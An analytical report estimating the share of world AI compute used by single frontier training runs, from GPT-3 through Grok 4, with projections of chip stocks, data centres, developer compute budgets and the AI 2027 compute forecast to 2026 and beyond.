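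GPT-4 was reportedly trained on about 25,000 A100s, though OpenAI has never confirmed the number. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the length of the run as 90 to 100 days. OpenAI finished the run in August 2022, so the calculation uses the world's stock of AI compute in mid-2022.

xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI puts the site at 100,000 H100e from September 2024 and 200,000 from February 2025. xAI did not necessarily use all of it for one run, so the capacity shares based on these numbers are closer to upper limits.

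Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 246 million H100-hours. It based this on details of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up since then, so Grok 3 must have used less. The table uses an assumed value of 200 million hours for Grok 3, with a range from 100 million to 246 million.

No published series of these shares is available for comparison. All the percentages in the table are original arithmetic.

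| Run | Year of stock used | H100e in the run | H100e-hours | Capacity share | Annual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1,260 | 0.46 million | 1.9% (1–4%) | 0.06% (0.03–0.13%) |
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 7,900 | 18 million | 1.8% (0.9–3.5%) | 0.46% (0.2–0.9%) |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 16,400 | 28 million | 0.8% (0.6–1.2%) | 0.12% (0.08–0.19%) |
| Grok 3 | 2024 | Up to 100,000 | About 200 million | 2.5% (0.9–3.6%) | 0.9% (0.3–1.6%) |
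| Grok 4 | 2025 | Up to 200,000 | 246 million | 2.7% (0.7–4%) | 0.3% (0.2–0.6%) |

For GPT-3 and GPT-4, the ranges allow for a true stock anywhere from half to double the estimate. For the later runs, they combine uncertainty about the delay before chips start work with an error of 20% either way in the stock. They also allow for fewer chips in both Grok runs and more chip-hours for Grok 4. All the ranges are judgements about plausible errors, not statistical confidence intervals.

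No run in the table clearly used more than 4% of the world's chips. The capacity shares of GPT-3, GPT-4 and the two Grok models are all around 2–3%, with differences small enough to be errors. Llama 3 405B's share was smaller, although its run used twice as many H100e as GPT-4's, because the world had nearly five times as much computing power by then.

The annual share did rise from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The central estimate grew sevenfold, and the ranges do not overlap.

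Grok 3's annual share is high partly because its run came late in 2024. Many of the chips operating by then had not existed in January, so the year's average supply was small compared with the supply during the run. Some of the run may also have fallen in early 2025. Using the twelve months centred on each run instead of the calendar year lowers Grok 3's share to about 0.5% and raises Grok 4's slightly to about 0.4%, both close to GPT-4's.

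One run is also much smaller than a leading developer's total supply, which Epoch AI puts at 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI in 2025.

### What Grok 4 consumed

Epoch AI describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 13 times the compute used to train Llama 3 405B.

The run used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 31 average wind turbines produce in a year. This estimate starts from the 246 million H100-hours. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, and servers, switches and other computing hardware bring the total to about twice that. Cooling and power conversion add another 20%, but chips in training draw about three-quarters of their maximum on average, so the average draw is 1.28 kilowatts per H100. If xAI had used all 200,000 H100e, the run would have lasted 51 days and drawn about 250 megawatts.

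Epoch AI puts the run's cost at $490 million. It reached that figure both from rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour and from the loss in value of purchased chips plus electricity. At the power prices it assumed, electricity made up about 5–13% of the total. Epoch AI also estimates that the run used 750 million litres of water, about three-quarters of it at the data centre and the rest in generating the electricity. It estimates emissions equivalent to 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide, assuming the power came from natural gas because xAI appears to have run the site mainly on gas turbines.

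These estimates depend on vague public statements by xAI, and Epoch AI warns that the compute and chip-hours are very uncertain. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. Doing 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 246 million H100-hours requires each chip to average 565 trillion operations per second. That is 57% of an H100's peak in BF16, compared with 41% for Llama 3 405B.

xAI may have done some of the arithmetic in FP8, which would make the speed easier to reach. Otherwise the compute is probably too high or the hours too low. At 41% utilisation in BF16, the same compute would take about 340 million H100-hours, and Grok 4's annual share would be 0.44% instead of 0.32%.

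### Why longer runs raised the annual share

Training compute is chip-hours multiplied by the useful speed of each chip. If utilisation stays the same, the annual share therefore changes at a rate given by

growth of annual share = growth of run compute ÷ growth of the stock

For example, if the compute of the largest runs grows fivefold in a year and the stock doubles, the annual share grows 2.5 times.

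According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the compute used to train frontier language models grew by a factor of 4.8 a year from 2020 to 2025, while the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips grew by a factor of 2.3 a year. At those rates, one frontier training run's share of annual world AI compute should have roughly doubled every year.

A developer can increase a run's compute by using more computing power at once or by running for longer. The identity therefore has a second form:

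growth of annual share = growth of capacity share × growth of run length

The computing power used for frontier training runs grew about 2.4 times a year, barely faster than the stock of computing power in Nvidia chips. Runs also became 1.4 times longer each year, which explains about half of the gap between the growth of total compute per run and the growth of that stock.

These numbers don't fully explain the growth, because 2.4 × 1.4 is only 3.4, well short of 4.8. Another calculation from the same source divides each run's compute by its duration. The resulting speed grew by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.3. Multiplying 3.2 by 1.4 gives 4.5, which is closer to 4.8. However, only 19 of the 42 models had a known duration, and they may not be typical. Depending on which estimate of speed growth is right, the capacity share grew by between 4% and 39% a year.

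The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 shows the effect more simply:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100e) | 1,260 | 7,900 | 6.2 times |
| Length of run (days) | 15 | 95 | 6.3 times |
| H100e-hours | 0.46 million | 18 million | 39 times |
| Average world stock (H100e) | 0.08 million | 0.45 million | 5.6 times |

OpenAI's chip capacity grew only slightly faster than the world's, so nearly all of the sevenfold rise in the annual share came from the run lasting 95 days instead of 15. The chip counts are unofficial, but moderate errors in them would not change the large difference in run length.

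The speed of the leading AI supercomputers has also grown at close to the same rate as the stock of Nvidia computing power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 machines and found that the speed of the leading ones rose 2.5 times a year from 2019 to early 2025. The number of chips per machine and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year.

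Individual machines can be far from that trend. At the start of 2019 the largest was Summit, a US government supercomputer with 27,648 V100s, which had about 13% of the computing power in Epoch AI's Nvidia series. By March 2025 the largest was Colossus, which was more than 50 times as fast as Summit but had only about 3% of the world's operating stock. Summit was built mainly for science, so its share is weak evidence of the share that AI training used in 2019, but it shows that one machine can have a much larger share than any of the five runs above.

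Longer runs cannot keep raising the annual share indefinitely, since Epoch AI considers runs of much more than a year unlikely.

### Did faster chip sales reverse the rise?

Epoch AI found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter by all the tracked makers grew 3.3 times a year from 2022 to 2025, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. The older Nvidia series grew more slowly, at 2.3 times a year, but it measures the accumulated stock of Nvidia chips over a longer period. In the stock table above, operating capacity grew about 2.9 times a year from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025.

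Growth was also uneven. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when H100 sales rose sharply, and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The 3.3 figure is an average over both periods.

If run compute had continued to grow 4.8 times a year and the stock had grown 3.3 times a year, the annual share would still have risen, though the faster growth in chip sales would have slowed the rise to about 45% a year. The capacity share would probably have fallen, however, because the computing power used for runs was growing only 2.4 to 3.2 times a year.

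The largest known runs did not keep up with that trend. Training H100e-hours grew by a factor of 13.7 between GPT-4 and Grok 4. The average stock grew by a factor of 19.7 between 2022 and 2025, so the annual share fell by about 30%, from 0.46% to 0.32%.

This comparison probably makes the fall look more certain than it is. GPT-4 is a poor starting point because it was unusually large for its time, with roughly ten times the compute of PaLM, another 2022 model. An error of a few tens of percent in GPT-4's chip count or in the 2022 stock would also erase the difference. If Grok 4 took 340 million H100-hours, its share was nearly the same as GPT-4's.

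The share fell from Grok 3 to Grok 4 mainly because the largest known run hardly grew. Its assumed chip-hours rose by less than a quarter, while chip sales more than tripled the average stock from 2024 to 2025.

There may also have been larger runs that nobody has identified. To match GPT-4's annual share, a run in 2025 would have needed about 350 million H100e-hours, equivalent to 200,000 H100s for 74 days. Several developers could have carried out a run of that size. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both trained across more than one cluster, so the size of the largest site did not limit either run.

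The annual share probably rose steeply until GPT-4 and then levelled off at roughly half a percent. It may have fallen modestly by 2025, but the data are too poor to confirm this.

### How the 8-bit unit affects the shares

An H100-equivalent is based on peak 8-bit speed, although developers used 16-bit formats for most large training runs before 2025. Epoch AI argues that the choice rarely matters, because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. The A100 has 0.32 times the H100's speed at both 8 and 16 bits. The H200, B200 and TPU v5p also have nearly the same speed relative to the H100 in both formats.

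TPU v4 is an exception because it runs no faster in 8 bits than in 16. Epoch AI therefore counts one TPU v4 as 0.14 H100e, but at 16-bit speed it equals 0.28 H100e (275 ÷ 989).

This affects PaLM, which Google trained on 6,144 TPU v4 chips and published in April 2022. The world's operating stock at the end of 2021 was about 310,000 H100e, nearly all of it A100s and V100s.

| Unit | PaLM's chips (H100e) | Capacity share |
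|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | 850 | 0.28% |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 1,710 | 0.55% |

The higher figure fits PaLM better because the model was trained in BF16. Both figures are somewhat too high because the 2021 stock excludes Google's own chips.

The unit has little effect on the shares of the five runs in the main table. None of them used TPU v4 chips, so only the stock could change. The sales table lists about 260,000 of these chips, and counting them at 16-bit speed would add 36,000 H100e, less than 2% of everything delivered by the end of 2023.

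The calculation for GPT-3 uses 16-bit speed for both the run and the stock, because GPT-3 was trained on V100s, whose matrix hardware has no 8-bit mode. V100s and closely related chips made up 96% of Nvidia's computing power in early 2020, so GPT-3's capacity share is roughly the number of V100s it used divided by the number in the world.

The choice of unit will matter again with Rubin, because the 8-bit unit overstates Rubin's 16-bit speed more than twofold. As Rubin chips enter the world's stock, a BF16 run on older hardware will appear to use a smaller share of world compute than it would in a 16-bit unit.

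## Developers' compute and final training runs in 2025 and 2026

The public record of the largest training runs is incomplete after Grok 4, a 2025 model that Epoch AI still listed as the largest known run in 2026. Developers of open models continue to publish parameter and token counts, but their runs are much smaller. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used about a seventy-fifth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index in November 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of the compute used to train either one.

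One run's share could still have been only so large. The number of chips in the largest data centre limits how many a developer could use in one place, and developers' budgets show roughly how much compute goes into final training runs.

### The world's chips in 2026

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold 20.2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, about 4 million of them in the last quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that rate, sales would have reached about 8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

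The 2026 rows in this table are projections based on that growth rate and, as before, on the assumption that chips start running one to two quarters after they are sold.

| End of | Sold to date (million H100e) | Operating (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 20 | 14.5 (12.7–16.4) |
| March 2026 | 25 | 18 (16–20) |
| June 2026 | 32 | 23 (20–25) |
| September 2026 | 40 | 29 (25–32) |

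Epoch AI also reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If that refers to all chips sold to date, the total would have risen from 16 million H100e in September 2025 to about 42 million a year later, which roughly agrees with the projected 40 million.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July. A slowdown would have little effect on the table. If quarterly sales had only doubled over the year, the operating stock in September would still have been about 28 million H100e.

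Google's chips are a growing part of the total. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e, more than that of all the world's AI chips at the end of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips shipped rose 65% from the previous quarter while their combined computing power doubled, because Broadcom was shipping faster models. The chips averaged 2.5 H100e each, slightly more than the 2.3 H100e of a TPU v7. The newer TPU 8i may explain the difference, as CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of it during its third fiscal quarter.

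### Why capacity for AI agents grew faster

The 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity is in peak 8-bit speed. Over the same year, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times, by Epoch AI's estimate. The estimate uses the institute's new Inference Performance Index, which also takes account of memory and the links between chips. (Inference means running a finished model.)

An agent works through a task in many steps, and most of what the model reads at each step is text it has already read. To avoid processing that text again, the system stores its attention keys and values. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations fill the chips' high-bandwidth memory with this data, so operators have to move some of it to slower memory. They also have to move it quickly between machines, or send each conversation to a machine that already holds its data. A chip with a high peak speed can therefore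 still be slow at running agents.

The two growth rates imply that an average H100e could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. The GB200 has slightly less memory and memory bandwidth per H100e than the H100, so much of the improvement probably came from its 72-chip domain and from chips with more memory, such as the GB300. The pattern could reverse as Rubin spreads, and H100e could begin to overstate the growth in capacity for agents. One Rubin chip counts as 8.8 H100e, but since Nvidia lowered its specifications in September 2026, it has only 5.7 times the H100's memory bandwidth (19,200 GB/s compared with 3,350) and 3.3 times its link bandwidth (3,000 GB/s compared with 900).

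Epoch AI considers conversions to H100e most accurate for training, because arithmetic speed usually limits training more than memory bandwidth does. A training run's share of world compute, measured in H100e, is therefore a reasonable estimate of its share of the world's capacity to train models. It is a less reliable guide to how many users or agents the same chips could have served.

### The largest data centre

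Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centre by computing power. Since August 2024, the largest centre's computing power has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year, somewhat faster than the world's chip sales. The trend is based on only ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI varied their sizes and dates within plausible errors, most estimates of annual growth fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times.

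| Date | Largest data centre | H100e | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 470,000 | 3.2% (2.9–3.7%) |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 3.8% (3.4–4.3%) |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 3.6% (3.2–4.0%) |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million | 4.8% (4.3–5.4%) |
| September 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 3.8% (3.4–4.3%) |

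The last column divides each site's capacity by the projected stock, and its ranges reflect only the delay before chips start operating. The lower figure for March, 3.4%, assumes that the operating stock that month was all 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

The July figure for Colossus 2 was a projection, so the peak of 4.8% is uncertain. By September, however, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) put the two Colossus sites at about 1.4 million H100e, or 1.1 million for Colossus 2 without the older site. In November, Epoch AI still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre.

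A larger site could be missing from Epoch AI's data, which cover only about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and concentrate on the United States. But Epoch AI searched for the largest sites first, and it thinks there are unlikely to be many bigger than those it found. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that it examined in November had only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

A single run may use only part of the largest site. A data centre can hold several separate clusters, and its operator may use it to serve users or rent out chips. Anthropic rents part of Colossus 2, for example. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but its largest disclosed run of 2025, which trained the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used only 32,000.

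Developers can also connect several sites for one run. Epoch AI considers training across separate campuses uncommon and says developers have so far demonstrated it only below frontier scale. The largest site's 3–5% is therefore a useful guide to the most that one run could have used, but a developer with several large sites could have exceeded it, up to the firm limit of its total compute.

### How much compute the leading developers have

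Five American developers probably have more compute than any others. Epoch AI estimated how much each had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. The last column shows Epoch's central estimates divided by an operating stock of 14.5 million H100e.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 12% |
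| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 8% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 7% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five developers together had about 42% of the world's operating AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also concluded that they probably had less than half, and estimated OpenAI's share at 10–15%.

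The figures count the chips each developer can use, including idle ones, rather than the chips it owns. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they rent much of it to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

#### Estimating OpenAI's compute from its power

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures into chips, Epoch AI counts about 1.45 kilowatts for each H100 and about 2.1 for each GB200, including the chip's share of the server, network and other computing equipment. One gigawatt can therefore power 690,000 H100s, or GB200s with the computing power of 1.2 million H100s.

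OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would have supplied 1.3 million H100e if all its chips had been H100s, and 2.3 million if all had been GB200s. Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million by assuming that OpenAI added chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a short delay.

Epoch AI also gives a 10% chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other building power. If they do, the power left for chips and other computing equipment would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and typical rental prices. The result was 1.64 million H100e, close to the first estimate. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

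Neither estimate includes the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which could add up to 25%.

#### Estimating the other four

The power figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. A rival's estimate is still weaker evidence than a company's own disclosure, and Epoch AI gives it a wider margin of error.

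For Google DeepMind, the difficulty is to separate the laboratory from its parent company. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, and its finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. Some of that half also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other:

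(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

This gives DeepMind about 1.6 million H100e, but the share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

Meta presents a similar problem because much of its computing goes to systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Meta's computing goes to its AI laboratory, but says this is based on rough evidence, some of which comes from offhand remarks on a podcast.

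SpaceXAI's total is more certain, because its owner has disclosed the number of chips at the two Colossus sites.

#### Growth in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Its share of the world's operating AI compute rose from about 8% to 12%, with almost all the increase in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both still expanding quickly. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put its 2026 compute spending at $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month.

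Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% in 2026. Newer chips do more computation per dollar, but higher rental prices offset some of that gain.

### How much goes to final training runs

A final training run is only the last stage in developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of these runs with companies' total spending on compute for research and development.

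| Company | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate what the final runs cost:

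cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assumed that utilisation was 15–35% during the main stage of training and that a GPU-hour cost $1.50–3.00. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s in BF16 would cost about $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per GPU-hour, and about $5.6 million at 15% and $3.00.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from scores for its answers, adds further uncertainty. The model spends much of this stage generating text, which leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused. The article's main text assumes 5–20% utilisation for this stage, but its appendix assumes 1–10%. At the lower range, the same training computation would take more chip time, which would raise the final runs' share.

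MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, accounts for much of the company's higher share. MiniMax did not disclose enough about the model for a precise estimate, and Denain and Wu put its cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. This figure is somewhat too low, because it excludes the cost of training the video models but still counts the rest of the research on them in the total.

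Z.ai's share could also be too high because the company's disclosed spending covers mainly rented computing and leaves out hardware it owns. Counting any research on its own machines would increase the total and lower the final runs' share.

A company behind the frontier might spend a smaller share of its R&D budget on experiments, since it can copy methods that others have tested. MiniMax's figure fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error ranges, so they cannot settle the question. In all three, however, final runs took well under half of the R&D budget.

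These are shares of spending. Final runs may account for a larger share of the operations performed, because engineers tune them to keep their chips busy, while chips used for experiments are often idle between jobs or during debugging. This difference matters less for the annual share, which counts chip-hours.

### What uses the rest

Much of the remaining R&D compute goes to experiments, in which developers test new ideas at several sizes before they commit to a full run. Developers also train some models they never release, and they use existing models to write training data. Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning as part of the final run when it produces a released model, but trials of new reinforcement-learning methods are research.

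Developers use similar amounts of compute for serving users and for R&D. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, while R&D had a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

Most of the world's AI compute is outside these five developers' labs. Recommender systems probably use a large part of it. Meta has trained its recommender systems, which are large transformers like language models, on thousands of GPUs. Other chips are used to run open models, train smaller developers' models, or work on images, video, biology and robotics. Epoch AI lists these as likely uses but does not estimate how much compute each one takes.

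### From company totals to a run's share

Multiplying these fractions gives an estimate of the compute used for final runs. OpenAI had about 12% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, half of it went to R&D, and final runs took about a tenth of R&D spending in 2024:

12% × 50% × 9.6% = 0.6%

The result is an annual share because the last two fractions describe full-year budgets. It covers all of OpenAI's final runs that year and mixes figures from 2024 and 2025.

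Using average capacity over each year instead of year-end totals makes the calculation more consistent. The averages below assume that OpenAI's computing power grew at a steady rate from each year-end to the next.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's average capacity (million H100e) | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| World's average operating stock (million H100e) | 2.6 | 8.9 |
| OpenAI's share of the stock | 8% | 10% |
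| R&D's share of OpenAI's compute | 74% | 50% |
| Final runs' share of R&D spending | 9.6% | 9.6% (2024 value) |
| Annual share of all final runs | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The R&D share for 2024 is the $5 billion of R&D spending divided by OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion, so the 2024 column doesn't mix years. However, the column's capacity figure may be too low. That figure implies that OpenAI paid about $3.60 per H100e-hour, when H100s rented for roughly $2 to $3. At those prices, the $480 million OpenAI spent on final runs would have bought 160 to 240 million H100e-hours, or 0.7–1.0% of the world's supply that year.

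The 2025 result depends most on the share of the R&D budget that went to final runs. Using MiniMax's 22.6% instead of OpenAI's 9.6% would raise the result to 1.1%. The same calculation for Anthropic, using its own R&D split and OpenAI's 9.6%, gives about 0.4%.

A single run's share would be smaller than any of these totals. At 0.5% of the year's world AI compute, OpenAI's final runs in 2025 used about 380 million H100e-hours. If the largest run used half of that, its annual share was about 0.25%, slightly below the 0.3% estimated for Grok 4. If a single run used all of it over 90 days, it would have needed about 175,000 H100e, or 2% of the year's average stock. Compute budgets therefore suggest a share similar to those of the known runs, and they provide no evidence of a much larger hidden run at OpenAI in 2025.

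OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the share going to final runs has not changed, they would get about $2.4 billion, which buys 0.8 to 1.2 billion H100e-hours at $2 to $3 each. The world's average operating stock in 2026 would be about 24 million H100e if sales keep growing at the recent rate, so OpenAI's final runs would use roughly 0.4–0.6% of the world's AI compute for the year. By comparison, a 90-day run on the whole of Colossus 2 would use 1.1%.

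The spending-based figure could be too high if compute prices are higher than assumed. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that rate, OpenAI's final runs would take less than 0.3% of the year's supply. The share of R&D compute that goes to final runs may also have changed since 2024. It could be well over a tenth if developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning for each model they release.

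## Forecasts of the share to 2030

Forecasters have mostly projected the world's total AI compute and how much of it each company will use. One run's share also depends on how much of its compute a company puts into a single run.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected all three quantities to the end of 2027. It supplements AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027.

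Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. Each year, chip makers would produce 1.65 times as much silicon area and get 1.35 times as much computing from the same area. He expected the main bottlenecks to be high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the chip.

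Dean also expected the leading company's share of the stock to grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. Multiplying the two growth rates gives the company 3.4 times as much compute each year. Dean used OpenAI as his example, so the forecast can be tested against OpenAI's later figures. The projected stocks in the last column assume that quarterly additions keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates.

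| | Dean's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 14.5 million operating |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | 50 million sold, 36 million operating (projected) |
| World stock, end of 2027 | 100 million H100e | 120 million sold, 88 million operating (projected) |
| OpenAI's average compute, 2025 | 1 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e |
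| OpenAI's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40 billion | $50 billion (planned) |
| OpenAI's power capacity, end of 2027 | 10 gigawatts | "Low double-digit" gigawatts (planned) |

The forecast has been fairly accurate so far, partly because two errors cancelled out. Dean's figure for the end of 2024, 8.5 million H100e, was too high, since Epoch AI's data imply roughly 7 million. He then expected the stock to double in 2025, but it tripled.

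He was less accurate about the Rubin chip. He expected it to have 2.4 times Blackwell's 16-bit speed, but it has 1.6 times. Its 8-bit speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's, so the stock could reach 100 million H100e on schedule with less 16-bit capacity than he expected.

### The shift away from pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. Post-training follows and now includes a large amount of reinforcement learning. Dean expected pretraining to almost disappear from the leading company's budget by late 2027:

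| Use of the company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 24% | 16% | 1% |
| Post-training | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In the scenario, the company spends 2027 improving a model it pretrained in 2026. AI researchers produce ideas faster than the company can test them, so experiments take up much more of its compute.

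Dean called this part "a best guess", and its starting point already looks doubtful. He estimated that 40% of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to training runs and 4% to experiments. Denain and Wu's estimate implies that the final training runs of released models took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year, and that most R&D compute went to other work. The gap is large, though the definitions differ, because Dean's figure could include runs that never led to a release.

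Dean also expected the share for serving customers to fall slightly in 2025, but the spending estimates suggest that it rose from about a quarter to about half. No public figures show how the leading developers divided their compute between pretraining and post-training in 2026, so his main prediction remains untested.

### A company's share and a run's share

A company can take a growing share of the world's chips while its largest run does not. Dean's table of hypothetical training runs gives the company's share and the fraction it uses for training. Multiplying them gives the run's capacity share:

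| Run in the scenario | Dates | Company's share of the world | Training's share of the company | Run's capacity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

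The company's share triples, but the run's share peaks at 5% and then falls because experiments get more of the chips.

Known training runs have been smaller than those forecast. Agent-1 would have used about 650,000 H100e, whereas the largest data centre at the end of 2025 had 470,000. Its training compute, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is eight times that of Grok 4, the largest known run. Developers could have trained larger models without disclosing the compute, so this is only weak evidence against the forecast.

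### How long leading developers can outgrow the world

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that the leading developers could soon run out of other people's compute to take over. OpenAI and Anthropic together had an estimated 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's had tripled in 2025. If both developers kept growing fourfold from a combined 20%, and the world threefold, their share would rise by a third each year:

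years to double = ln 2 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) = 2.4

After five years they would have about 84% of the world's compute. The five leading developers together already had about 42%, so at the same rates they would use all of it in three years.

Once developers' share of the world's AI compute can no longer rise, their training runs can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips. Growth would then have to slow unless the world added chips faster. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year.

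How fast spending must grow depends on how quickly chips become cheaper. Computing per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year, which would require spending to grow 3.1 times a year (4 ÷ 1.3). In 2025, however, the stock tripled while the largest cloud companies increased investment by only 70%, which implies that computing per dollar improved by about 75%. If that continued, spending would need to grow 2.3 times a year. Even at that lower rate, spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $12 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of today's world output.

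Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It does not predict a sudden halt, because even if spending stayed flat, it would add chips for years, and developers would keep improving their methods.

### Testing the argument in late 2026

The world's compute has grown more slowly than assumed in the argument. Epoch AI estimated that capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over the year to autumn 2026, which gives developers less room to expand.

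Developers' spending is still growing faster than that. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's reported quarterly figures add up to about $29 billion for 2026 if it spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. With OpenAI's planned $50 billion, the two companies' spending would rise from $23 billion in 2025 to $79 billion in 2026, 3.4 times as much.

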